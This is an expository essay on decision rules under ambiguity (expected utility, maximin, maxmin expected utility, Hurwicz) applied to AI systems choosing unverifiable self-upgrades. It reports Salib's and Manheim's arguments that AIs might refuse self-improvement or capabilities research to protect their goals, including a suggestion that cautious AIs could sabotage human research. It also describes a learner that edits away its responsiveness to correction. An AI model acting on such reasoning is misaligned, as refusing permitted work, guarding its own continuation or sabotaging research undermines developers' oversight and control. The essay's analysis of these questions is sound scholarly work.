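# Ambiguity aversion, maximin and minimax regret for self-upgrades that cannot be verified

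## Self-upgrades whose chance of failure cannot be estimated

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person or a machine, should choose when it does not know how its options will turn out. The usual advice is to weigh each possible outcome by its probability, but for some choices the evidence does not supply probabilities. For example, a machine or the people who build it may be able to replace part of its design with something that looks better, when nobody can say how likely the replacement is to go wrong. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices. An agent can, for instance, judge an option by its worst outcome, or by how far it might fall short of the best alternative. An agent might accept an upgrade under one rule and reject the same upgrade under another. An agent that can rewrite itself can also replace its decision rule, because the rule is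 part of its design.

The agent can either *upgrade*, which means installing the modified design, or *keep* its present one. An upgrade is an *unverifiable self-upgrade* when the agent can neither prove that the change will succeed nor estimate its chance of success from a relevant track record. Failure can range from a program that learns more slowly than before to one that pursues goals its earlier version would have rejected.

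### What a self-upgrade can change

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) divides a self-modifying learner into five parts. Its hypotheses are the patterns it can represent, so a system that has lost the means to represent deception cannot learn much from being corrected about deception. Its learning algorithm determines how much it updates on new evidence. Its memory holds logs and stored context, and its goals define what counts as utility. Its approval layer accepts, rejects or defers proposed edits to the other parts, and possibly to itself.

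An edit can damage one of these parts without reducing performance. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that receives reward for completing tasks and correction from humans. It edits its own learning algorithm so that the weight on correction shrinks toward zero, while it keeps getting better at its tasks. Goals are also less separate from the rest of the design than they seem. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models edits to an agent's policy (its mapping from past events to its next action) separately from edits to its utility function, but finds that changing the utility function can produce any change in future policy.

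For now, people make most of these decisions. Usually a developer accepts or rejects a change that an AI system may have helped to write. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of tasks that take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. It also describes humans as still central to the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and found that benchmark capabilities had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before,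 with AI accounting for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Yet it judged AI not yet capable of highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports. An AI system that later approved changes to itself would face the same choice that developers face now, perhaps with nobody outside to overrule it.

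### Why the failure probability may be out of reach

A proof that the upgrade works would remove the need to estimate its chance of failure, but a theorem of logic is an obstacle to such a proof. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove in some formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, and wants to build a successor that works the same way. The agent cannot list the successor's actions in advance, because a useful successor will meet situations that the agent has not worked through. It has to argue in general terms instead. The successor will act only when T contains a proof that the action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so the successor's actions will be safe.

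A consistent agent cannot take the middle step, because of Löb's theorem. The theorem states that if a system T proves, of some sentence S, "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. A system that proved this conditional for every sentence would therefore prove every sentence, including false ones. By this route, the agent can certify only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, so the systems grow weaker over many generations. LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an entry on a discussion forum where much of this work appeared, uses the problem's usual name, the Löbian obstacle.

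*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recalls Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It also sketches proofs that certain expected-utility maximizers have no reason to modify themselves, though in a formalism where every self-modification is sure to work. Löb's theorem therefore does not prevent an agent from giving up on certainty and using a probability of failure instead, but the agent needs some basis for that probability.

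People ordinarily estimate a chance of failure from a record of similar cases. An insurer does not know whether a particular house will burn down, but it knows roughly what share of such houses do. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, generally because the situation is "in a high degree unique". A learning algorithm that an agent has just designed for itself fits that description rather well.

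Even a long history of edits may not give an agent the group of instances it needs to estimate the chance that the next edit will fail, because the history may record the wrong quantity. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues find a mismatch between the programming benchmark scores of coding agents that edit their own code and the agents' potential for further self-improvement. A record of rising scores is therefore a poor guide to whether the next edit will leave the agent better able to improve itself.

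A series of good edits can even lead toward a bad one. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Whenever a polynomial of one degree higher raises its utility on the evidence it has, the learner allows itself that degree. Each added degree also enlarges the set of rules the learner can express, and if the degree has no cap, the set eventually becomes too large for a finite sample to discriminate among the rules in it. The learner can then fit its data and still be wrong about new cases. The paper's general theorem covers learning guarantees that hold for any data distribution, provided the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Self-modification preserves these guarantees if and only if a uniform bound limits the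 capacity of every model the agent's edits can reach.

Trying an upgrade to see what happens works if the agent can undo it. Wang and colleagues argue that some edits take a learner past a point of no return, after which further feedback may not restore its ability to take correction. In a small synthetic experiment, they stopped training one learner at a fixed budget, let another train past it, and then gave both the same corrective training. Accuracy before the correction was almost identical (0.917 and 0.915), but the improvement from the correction was about 12 percent smaller in the learner that had trained longer. Both gains were tiny (0.0050 and 0.0044) and their spreads overlap almost entirely, so the experiment illustrates a mechanism but does little to establish how often it occurs. The argument about irreversibility does not depend on this experiment. An agent can, and often should,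 run a modified copy in isolation first, but such a trial covers a finite set of situations, and the doubt may be about how the copy learns outside that set.

The agent that estimates an upgrade's chance of failure may itself be unreliable. If the upgrade alters the approval layer, the agent inspects the result by the altered standards, so an upgrade that has spoiled those standards can pass its own inspection. Even before the change, an agent with flawed judgment must use that judgment to examine a proposed repair. Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if it improves performance on independent validation data by a set margin and keeps the learner's capacity under a cap that depends on the amount of data. Under their assumptions, edits that meet both conditions also improve performance on the underlying distribution. In the 2026 paper, they concede that the test is worth little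 if the agent can rewrite the conditions, and they suggest external approval, hardware-level constraints or monitors that the agent cannot edit, each of which has limits.

Many self-upgrades do not have this problem. A developer can prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same output as the old one, and thousands of past training runs may bear on a small change to a learning rate. The upgrades that cannot be verified are new in kind, affect how the agent learns or judges, and may be hard to reverse. They probably also offer the largest gains.

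### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urns

*Utility* is a number that represents how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. It need not track money. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(option) = Σ (probability of outcome × utility of outcome).

A bet that pays a prize worth 1 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. To calculate expected utility, an agent needs a probability for each outcome. When the evidence does not determine those probabilities, decision theorists now generally call the situation *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty.

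One might reply that the agent can always come up with a number, and Knight thought that people do. In his view, a person facing a single isolated case turns an opinion into the form "a successes in b trials" and treats it like any other probability, so whether the odds can be measured does not affect what the person does. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, produced choices in which people act differently depending on whether the odds can be measured.

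Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour. You do not know the mix in urn B. You choose an urn and a colour, and win $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but for both colours they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

Suppose that such a person maximizes expected utility and has a subjective probability q that a ball from urn B is red. If the utility of $100 is 1 and the utility of nothing is 0, betting on red from urn A is worth 0.5 and betting on red from urn B is worth q, so the first preference implies q < 0.5. Betting on black from urn B is worth 1 − q, so the other preference implies 1 − q < 0.5, which means q > 0.5. No value of q satisfies both. Changing the utilities doesn't help, since the contradiction requires only that the person prefers $100 to nothing.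 Ellsberg concluded that people who choose like this can't be described as maximizing expected utility with any probabilities. He also thought that their behaviour was deliberate and orderly, and that a simple decision rule could describe it.

This pattern is called *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for bets with known probabilities over matching bets with unknown ones, even when it means giving something up. Whether the preference is reasonable is a separate question. Some people may suspect that whoever filled urn B did so to cheat them, which would be a belief about the odds rather than an attitude to ambiguity. The aversion also seems to depend on comparison, since people who consider an unknown urn without a known one beside it do not show it. A bettor can also remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to name, which makes the probability of winning from urn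 B exactly one half, whatever the mix. An agent considering a self-upgrade has no such remedy, because it can stake its future on the new design working but ordinarily has no bet that wins if the design fails.

An agent that declines to settle on one probability can use a *credal set*, the set of all probability functions consistent with its evidence. For urn A, the set has one member, which gives red a probability of 0.5. For urn B, it contains every value of q from 0 to 1 that some mix of 100 balls would produce. If the agent learned that at least 20 balls were red and at least 20 black, the set would shrink to the values from 0.2 to 0.8. A bet therefore has a range of expected utilities, one for each member of the set. The agent could weight the members and average them, but that would give it a single probability again, which it was trying to avoid. Defenders of credal sets face a difficulty,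 because the evidence seldom determines the boundaries of the set any better than it would have determined a single probability.

### The running example

An agent has designed a new learning algorithm for itself. Keeping its present design is the baseline, with a utility of 0. Installing the new algorithm has a utility of 10 if the algorithm works and −90 if it fails.

| | The new design works | The new design fails |
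|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | +10 | −90 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 |

Let G = 10 be the gain, L = 90 the size of the loss and p the probability of failure. The agent knows only that p lies between 0.02 and 0.30. These bounds might come from past records in which 2 in 100 small edits to the present algorithm went wrong, as did 30 in 100 complete redesigns in other systems. The new design is bolder than the edits but more familiar than the redesigns, and the agent has no principled way to place its failure rate between theirs. The agent's credal set therefore contains every value of p from 0.02 to 0.30.

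The example simplifies by treating G and L as known, although an agent that cannot estimate the chance of failure may well be unsure how bad failure would be. It also simplifies by measuring both by the agent's present goals. If an upgrade corrupted those goals, the upgraded agent might be quite satisfied with the result, but the table would still use the present agent's value for that outcome, such as −90.

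The loss from a failed upgrade is nine times the gain from a successful one, so upgrading and not upgrading have the same expected utility when the probability of failure is 0.10. The agent's range of possible failure probabilities includes values both above and below 0.10.

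## The expected-utility test of an upgrade

An agent that maximizes expected utility compares two numbers. If the upgrade fails with probability p, it works with probability 1 − p, so its expected utility is (1 − p)G − pL. Keeping the present design has a utility of 0. The expected advantage of upgrading over keeping is therefore

D(p) = (1 − p)G − pL − 0 = G − p(G + L).

The agent upgrades when D(p) is positive and keeps when D(p) is negative. Setting D(p) to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

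p* = G/(G + L).

In the running example G + L = 100, so D(p) = 10 − 100p and p* = 0.10. Each extra percentage point of failure probability lowers the expected utility of upgrading by one unit. If p is 0.08, upgrading is worth 2 units more than keeping the present design, and the agent upgrades. If p is 0.16, upgrading is worth 6 units less, and the agent does not upgrade. Both values lie between 0.02 and 0.30, so the evidence is consistent with either choice.

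The agent only needs to know whether p is above or below p*, so an upper bound below p* would be enough to justify the upgrade. The threshold p* depends on the ratio of the loss to the gain. When they are equal, p* is 0.5. When the loss is 999 times the gain, p* is 0.001, and the agent would have to distinguish a failure rate of one in 500 from one in 2,000, which few track records could support. If G is 10 and p is known only to lie between 0.02 and 0.30, the agent should upgrade when the loss is below about 23 and should not when it is above 490. Between those losses, the range is too wide to settle the choice.

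### How a maximizer arrives at one number

A maximizer that is unsure about p can list hypotheses about p, give each a weight and take the average. Suppose that the new learning algorithm either resembles a small edit, which fails with probability 0.02, or a complete redesign, which fails with probability 0.30. If the agent puts weight w on the small edit, its average failure probability is

0.02w + 0.30(1 − w) = 0.30 − 0.28w.

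Since D(p) is linear in p, its average over the hypotheses equals D at the average p, so the agent can use the average and ignore the spread. Equal weights give an average p of 0.16, and the agent refuses the upgrade. A weight w of about 0.79 on the small edit gives 0.08, and it accepts. The decision changes at w = 5/7, or about 0.71, but the agent has no better track record for w than it had for p.

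The agent could instead estimate p from its records by counting failures among similar cases. Philosophers call such a group of cases a *reference class*, and the difficulty is choosing which one to use. If the agent has records of 100 small edits and 100 redesigns, it can pool them and find 32 failures in 200 cases, a rate of 0.16. If it had made 400 small edits with the same failure rate, the pool would contain 38 failures in 500 cases, a rate of 0.076, and the agent would upgrade. The estimate changes only because the agent made more small edits in the past, although the new algorithm is the same. A narrower class would fit the new algorithm better but contain fewer cases, and the class of algorithms exactly like the new one is empty.

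The *principle of indifference* gives possibilities equal probabilities when the agent has no reason to favour one over another, so it can supply a probability even without records. This works well for a die, because the symmetry of the cube suggests which cases to treat as equal. An upgrade has no such symmetry. If the agent divides the possibilities into "works" and "fails", p is 0.5 and D(p) is −40. Suppose instead that the agent expects the new algorithm to damage one of ten components, has no idea which, and knows that only damage to its approval layer would be fatal. Then p is 0.1, and upgrading and keeping have equal expected utility. If the agent then notices that its approval layer consists of two modules and counts them separately, damage to two of the eleven components would be fatal. Changing only the list of parts in this way raises p to about 0.18 and lowers D(p) to about −8.

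The same problem arises if the agent applies the principle only within the range from 0.02 to 0.30, on the grounds that the evidence already excludes 0.5. If it spreads its probability evenly over the failure rates in that range, the average is 0.16 and it does not upgrade. But it could equally describe the range as one failure in 50 upgrades to one in about 3.3, and spread its probability evenly over the number of upgrades per failure. The average failure probability is then about 0.058, D(p) is about +4.2, and the agent upgrades. Knowing how such algorithms tend to fail might give the agent a reason to prefer one description, but it lacks that knowledge when it cannot verify the self-upgrade.

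### The charge of false precision

Critics of single probabilities call this false precision. An agent that calculates an expected advantage of −6 has evidence that fits +2 just as well, but the result doesn't show this. An agent that has watched 16 percent of several thousand similar upgrades fail also gets the same number as one that has averaged two guesses.

The usual reply is that the agent has to choose anyway. If it installs the upgrade, it acts like a maximizer that puts p at 0.10 or lower, and if it keeps its current version, it acts like one that puts p at 0.10 or higher. Waiting means keeping the current version for now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has defended this reply. He grants that people cannot find precise probabilities by introspection and that the truth may be something they never thought of. On his view,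 these are ordinary limits of a reasoner with finite time and memory, so people should correct for known biases and then act on their best guess.

A maximizer can also treat a guess differently from a measured frequency, because further evidence can be more valuable when the probability is a guess. Suppose a test would reveal whether the new algorithm behaves like a small edit or like a redesign, and the agent gives the two equal weight. Without the test, it keeps its current algorithm, for a utility of 0. With the test, it has an even chance of learning that p is 0.02, in which case it upgrades for an expected gain of 8. Otherwise it keeps its current algorithm. The test is therefore worth up to 4 units. If long records had already established a failure rate of 0.16 for algorithms of exactly this kind, the agent would have no such uncertainty to resolve by testing.

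But a single choice shows only that the agent acts as if p were on one side of 0.10, not that it has a credence of 0.16 or any other particular number. And some patterns of choice, like those in Ellsberg's urn examples, fit no credence at all. Soares describes a friend, whom he calls Sir Percy, who knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Percy refuses to pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1.10 on heads, because at the low end of the range he expects to get back only 44 cents. He refuses the matching ticket on tails for the same reason. But he will buy both tickets together, since they cost $1 and are certain to return $1.10. If he were maximizing expected money, his probability of heads would have to be both below about 0.45 and above about 0.55.

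### Paranoid Perry and Cautious Caul

Soares then asked whether an agent that maximizes expected utility could make Percy's choices, and he constructed two that do.

Paranoid Perry believes that nature picks the coin's bias after Perry has picked a bet, and always picks the bias that is worst for Perry. Given that belief, Perry maximizes expected utility by refusing each ticket on its own and buying the two as a pair. Cautious Caul believes that every bias between 0.4 and 0.6 is real in some part of the world, and that each part contains a version of Caul. Caul cares only about the version with the worst odds. A ticket on heads is bad for the version whose coin lands heads 40 percent of the time, and a ticket on tails is bad for the version whose coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, so Caul refuses both. The pair makes every version 10 cents richer, so Caul buys it.

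Neither Perry nor Caul would install the new learning algorithm. Perry expects nature to respond to the upgrade by setting the failure probability at 0.30, which gives an expected utility of −20. Caul would consider only the version of itself for which 0.30 is the true probability, and would also get −20.

Soares uses a tennis match to make both agents, Perry and Caul, look strange. One of two players wins 99 matches out of 100 against the other, but the agent doesn't know which. A bookmaker offers two dollars in winnings for each dollar staked on whichever player the agent names. Someone who thought each player equally likely to be the better one would expect to gain 50 cents per dollar staked. Perry refuses the bet because it is convinced that whichever player it names will be the weaker one. Caul refuses because it cares only about the part of the world where the player it names is the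 weaker one.

So an agent that makes ambiguity-averse choices may still be maximizing expected utility, with Perry's belief or Caul's preferences. Soares considers both agents consistent but mad, and he rejects Percy's rule for the same reason. That rejection is a little too quick, because although Percy chooses as if he believed in a hostile nature, he need not believe in one. He may want a guarantee that holds across the whole range. Percy is harder to defend in the tennis match, where he turns down a favourable bet. Perry and Caul also need a way to decide which uncertainties to treat as ambiguous, and Soares leaves this open. If Caul treated every uncertainty that way, it would judge the upgrade by its worst outcome, −90, and would refuse even if p were tiny.

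Perry's suspicion is sometimes sensible, and a maximizer can share it without accepting Perry's metaphysics. If the new algorithm came from another system that stood to gain from its installation, a maximizer could take this as evidence of a hidden flaw. It might raise the probability it assigns to failure from 0.08 to 0.12 and refuse the upgrade. An agent that picks the upgrade with the highest estimate from many possible upgrades has a related reason for doubt, because that estimate is likely to be too high.

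### Would an AI have reason to fear its successor?

Writers on AI risk have generally assumed that a capable AI would want to improve itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of a book that Soares co-wrote, states, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will", because being smarter helps with almost any goal. The legal scholar Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this argument, which is about G, leaves out the danger that an improved AI would pose to the original. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would behave, whether or not it has feelings.

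Salib takes his three premises from the standard argument that humans should be wary of building AI more capable than themselves. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that any goal can accompany any level of capability. The second, instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to protect itself and acquire resources. The third is that alignment, which means making such a system pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard. None of these depends on the maker being human. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on.

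Salib doubts that an AI would be much better placed than humans to solve the problem, even though it can copy its objective function (the formula that scored it during training) into its successor. If the formula counts only the paperclips each system makes itself, the successor will compete with the original AI for resources. A formula that scores both systems together would avoid this, but the original AI may not care about what the formula measures. Training can produce a system whose goal merely coincided with reward during training, which is called goal misgeneralization.

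Salib cites an experiment in which an agent received reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers moved the agent to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal. It would then regard a successor that preferred to cast paperclips as a failure, even if the successor made more of them. To pass on its actual goals, the AI would have to locate them among billions of parameters, and humans don't know how to do that either.

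Salib argues that whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three capabilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved version with its present goals. If the AI can align its successors before it can recognize the risk, it never has a reason to pause, and it improves itself as far as it can. If it recognizes the risk first, it stops and waits until it can align a successor, though it will already have made some progress if it could improve itself before it recognized the risk.

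Salib thinks AIs will most likely learn to recognize the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the result, because in his view each task requires most of the abilities needed for the previous one, plus something more. An AI can recognize the risk if it knows that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must also be able to do frontier machine learning research. To align the result, it has to find one of the few capable designs that share its goals among the many that don't. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs are about as capable as people, "at least if the AIs have any say".

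Salib finds some comfort even if one of the more dangerous orders is likely. If AIs usually learned alignment before self-improvement, alignment would have to be the easier task. Humans can already improve AI, so they should then be close to solving alignment themselves. This inference is weaker than it looks, because an AI that can align a successor with its own goals has not necessarily aligned anything with human goals. The AI might also have tools that its developers lack, such as direct access to its own workings.

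### The argument as a claim about p and p*

Salib does not put numbers on his argument, but it amounts to the claim that p exceeds p*. Failure here means that the successor's goals conflict with the original's. In his argument, p is high because alignment is hard, and p* is low because the successor would be a powerful rival, which makes L large. If the loss is nine times the gain, a failure probability of 11 percent is enough to justify refusing the upgrade. If the loss is no larger than the gain, the probability must be more than 50 percent. The difficulty of alignment therefore cannot justify refusal without some estimate of the loss relative to the gain.

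Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, needs no estimate because he assumes that failure is certain. He describes an economy in which stronger agents can take everything that weaker agents own. An AI that makes paperclips begins without this power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialized in gaining power. Such a specialist would spend all the resources it seized on more power and return none to the paperclip maker. The paperclip maker would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off. In the notation used here, p equals 1, which exceeds p* whatever the gain and the loss. Salib, writing later, considers these assumptions too strong and tries to do without them, but failure is then no longer certain, and Gans's result depends on that certainty.

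There is little evidence about the size of p. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which alignment-related outcomes shifted over a limited sequence of updates, and leaves open what happens over longer sequences. These shifts are a reason to think p is above zero, but they don't show that it is above any particular threshold.

The decision also depends on the value of keeping. If keeping has a utility of K instead of 0, the agent should upgrade when p is below (G − K)/(G + L). Suppose developers will soon shut the agent down in favour of a newer model, or a rival AI is about to overtake it, so K is −50. In the running example, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.60, and the agent should upgrade at every failure probability its evidence allows. Salib recognizes that such competition could push AIs into improvements that none of them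 wants. He suggests that they might coordinate better than humans, for instance by showing one another their code, but concedes that understanding another system's code may be hard.

The prospect of replacement can also count against helping with AI research. Manheim points out in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that, under present arrangements, an AI that works on better AI is building its own replacement, and its developer will discard it once the replacement is ready. Such an AI gains little from success unless the replacement shares its goals. This makes G smaller, which would lower p* even if the AI expected the research to go well.

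### Improvements that create no successor, and agents that accept one

Many improvements, such as running on faster processors, consulting better data or starting more copies of the same system, do not involve building a new agent. *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement*, a LessWrong post, makes much the same argument as Salib. One commenter replies that an AI already contains its own values and can improve parts that have nothing to do with them. Another asks how it could find those parts without knowing where its values are stored. A commenter on *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM*, where "FOOM" means very rapid self-improvement, adds that an AI could model itself, inspect itself and experiment on copies of itself far more easily than humans can.

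Salib anticipates some of these replies. Exact copies have the same goals, but if the goal is "maximize the metal that I bend", "I" refers to a different system in each copy, so the copies compete. He accepts that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, though he thinks a large enough increase in speed might change what a system prioritizes. He also notes that an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get better hardware, which people would probably notice.

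Low-risk improvements are a serious problem for Salib's prediction of a plateau. Suppose a hardware upgrade has a gain of 2, a loss of 18 and a failure probability of 0.01. Its break-even probability is 0.10, the same as in the running example, but its expected advantage is 2 − 0.01 × 20 = +1.8, so a maximizer would accept it. An AI could make many such upgrades before running out, and might become far more capable without ever retraining itself. Salib's argument is most convincing for upgrades that change how a system learns or what it values, which are also the hardest to verify.

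Other replies concern L. A commenter under *truepath's shortform*, a forum page that discusses the same puzzle, suggests that an AI might not mind having different goals later. Such an AI loses little when an upgrade changes its goals, so its p* is close to 1. An AI might also want there to be as much intelligence in the world as possible and be content for its successor to destroy it. A successor that kept only the more important goals might still be worth having if it had much more power to pursue them. Manheim considers AIs that have no interest in self-preservation, or that trust their successors to carry on their goals. He thinks even these AIs would be wrong to speed up AI research before anyone has solved alignment, unless they value the acceleration for its own sake.

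A few such agents would be enough to make Salib's prediction wrong. If 99 AIs out of 100 refused to build a more capable successor, the remaining one would still build it. That AI might not care about its goals, or it might have underestimated p. The prediction therefore also requires the cautious AIs to stop the others, and Salib suggests that they might sabotage human research to prevent the creation of new, less cautious AIs.

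Recent experience does not test the prediction directly. In 2024 Salib observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could explain the risk argument but did not seem very good at machine learning research. AI systems now do a growing share of that research, while alignment remains unsolved, so the capabilities seem to be arriving in the order he expected. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so without further help, and when he asked it to improve the small model, it tried a range of changes, apparently with some success. The new model was much weaker than the system that trained it and could hardly have threatened it, so the system's cooperation is weak evidence of how an AI would treat a more capable successor.

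Progress has not levelled off, but Salib's prediction is about what AIs would do if they decided which models to build, and people still make that decision. Developers can also change what an AI is inclined to do. Manheim acknowledges that a company could penalize a model for refusing to work on its successor, or try again until it had a model that agreed.

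## Maximin and other worst-case tests

An expected-utility maximizer in the running example has to settle on a failure probability above or below 0.10, and its evidence favours neither side. An agent can avoid that step by comparing how badly each option could turn out. Its choice then depends on whether it considers each option's worst outcome or the worst probabilities consistent with its evidence.

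### Maximin

An agent that uses *maximin* finds the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. If U(a, s) is the utility of option a when the world is in state s, then in the notation of Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, the value of an option is

V(a) = min over s of U(a, s).

The statistician Abraham Wald made the maximin rule prominent around 1950. He stated it in an equivalent form, as minimizing the maximum loss.

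Upgrading can end at −90 and keeping ends at 0, so the agent keeps its present design. The comparison doesn't use p or G, so the agent would still refuse if only one such upgrade in a billion failed, or if success had a utility of ten million instead of 10. The threat of replacement changes the choice only if it lowers the utility of keeping below −90. When keeping had a utility of −50, a maximizer upgraded at any failure probability below 0.60, but an agent using maximin keeps its design because −90 is still worse than −50.

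Gulko and Leung propose a variant called maximin safety. The agent measures each option's margin over the worst available option in each state, then chooses the option whose smallest margin is largest. With only the two options in the running example, upgrading has no margin if the design fails and keeping has none if it works, so they tie. Adding a botched copy of the upgrade, worth 5 if the design works and −95 if it fails, breaks the tie. Upgrading is then at least 5 better than the worst option in both states, while keeping still has no margin if the design works, so the agent upgrades.

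Gulko and Leung designed the rule partly to explain why people choose an option more often when a worse version of it is also available. In an experiment they describe, 36 percent of people chose a good pen over $6 in cash, and 46 percent of another group chose it when an ugly pen was a third option. The same habit would be a weakness in an agent that rewrites itself, because anyone could make it more likely to accept an upgrade by also offering a slightly worse one.

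### The lowest expected utility

Maximin makes no use of what the agent does know, which is that p lies between 0.02 and 0.30. *Maxmin expected utility*, or MMEU, does use it. The agent calculates the expected utility of an option under every probability function P in its credal set C, and takes the lowest:

V(a) = min over P in C of EU_P(a).

Since D(p) = 10 − 100p falls as p rises, upgrading has its lowest value, −20, at p = 0.30. Keeping is worth 0 under every P, so the agent refuses. The lower end of the range does not affect this choice, and the agent would upgrade only if the upper end were below 0.10. If C contained every failure probability from 0 to 1, the lowest value would be −90, as under maximin. If C contained a single probability, the agent would be an ordinary maximizer. The size of C therefore determines where the agent falls between maximin and ordinary maximization.

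*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986 working paper, published 1989) derives this rule from six conditions on an agent's preferences. The options include mixtures, such as tossing a fair coin to choose between two other options. Four of the conditions are also standard for expected utility. First, the agent can rank any two options, and its rankings are transitive. Second, if it prefers f to g and g to h, then a mixture of f with a small enough chance of h is still better than g, and a mixture of h with a small enough chance of f is still worse than g. Third, if one option is at least as good as another in every state, it is at least as good overall. Fourth, the agent prefers at least one option to another.

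The other two conditions are certainty independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty independence means that if an agent prefers f to g, and each is mixed in the same proportion with a constant option (one that has the same value in every state), the agent prefers the mixture containing f. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent's choice takes effect or it receives a utility of 5 instead. Keeping then has a value of 2.5 and upgrading a value of −7.5, so the agent still prefers to keep.

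Expected utility requires the classical independence condition, under which mixing two options in the same proportion with any third option leaves the preference between them unchanged, even if the third option's value depends on the unknown state. An agent that uses MMEU violates this condition. Let h be a bet that pays 100 if the new design is faulty and nothing if it is sound. An even mixture of upgrading and h is worth 5 if the design is sound and (−90 + 100)/2 = 5 if it is faulty. An even mixture of keeping and h is worth 0 if the design is sound and 50 if it is faulty, so at the lowest probability of a fault, 0.02, its expected utility is 0.02 × 50 = 1. The agent prefers keeping to upgrading, but when each is mixed with h, it prefers the mixture with upgrading.

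Gilboa and Schmeidler regard this kind of reversal as reasonable because h is a hedge that cancels the agent's exposure to the unknown probability. The hedge doesn't change an expected-utility maximizer's preference, because the difference between the two mixtures is 5 − 50p, which is half of D(p) and so has the same sign for every p.

Uncertainty aversion is the condition that makes the agent cautious. Under this condition, an agent that is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. An example of such a mixture is tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on in Ellsberg's unknown urn.

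The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the first five conditions (all except the one that rules out being indifferent to everything) if and only if some utility function and some closed, convex set of probability functions represent them as MMEU. Closed and convex means that the set includes its end points and all averages of its members, as the range from 0.02 to 0.30 does. Adding the sixth condition makes the set unique. Like others of its type, the theorem shows that the agent chooses as if it had such a set. The set does not have to match the agent's evidence, so an agent could satisfy every condition with a range from 0.02 to 0.09 and install the upgrade.

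### Weighting the worst case against the best

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed that an agent give weight w to each option's worst outcome and 1 − w to its best, then choose the option with the highest weighted average. Upgrading scores −90w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 100w, so the agent accepts if w is below 0.10. This threshold is the same as the break-even probability because, with only two outcomes, w takes the place of the failure probability in the expected-value formula.

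Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also gives a version for agents with credal sets, in which the weights apply to the lowest and highest expected utilities. For upgrading these are −20 and +8, so the score is

−20w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 28w.

The agent upgrades if w is below 8/28, or about 0.286. An agent that weights the two cases equally scores the upgrade at −6 and refuses. (The encyclopedia puts its weight on the best case, so in its notation the weight has to exceed 0.714.)

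In this one choice, the agent behaves like a maximizer that assigns the upgrade a failure probability of 0.02 + 0.28w, which is 0.244 when w = 0.8. But a bet that the design will fail has its worst case at the low end of the range, so the agent values that bet as if the failure probability were 0.076. No single probability fits both choices. The weight w expresses the agent's pessimism, and no evidence about the upgrade bears on it directly.

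Hurwicz's larger aim was to find out what complete ignorance requires. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a philosophy blog post, gives a simplified version of his argument. Arrow and Hurwicz published a later form of the argument in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. Besides transitivity and a weak dominance condition, the argument uses two conditions. It should not matter to the agent which possibility has which utility, or whether the agent counts two possibilities with the same utility separately or as one.

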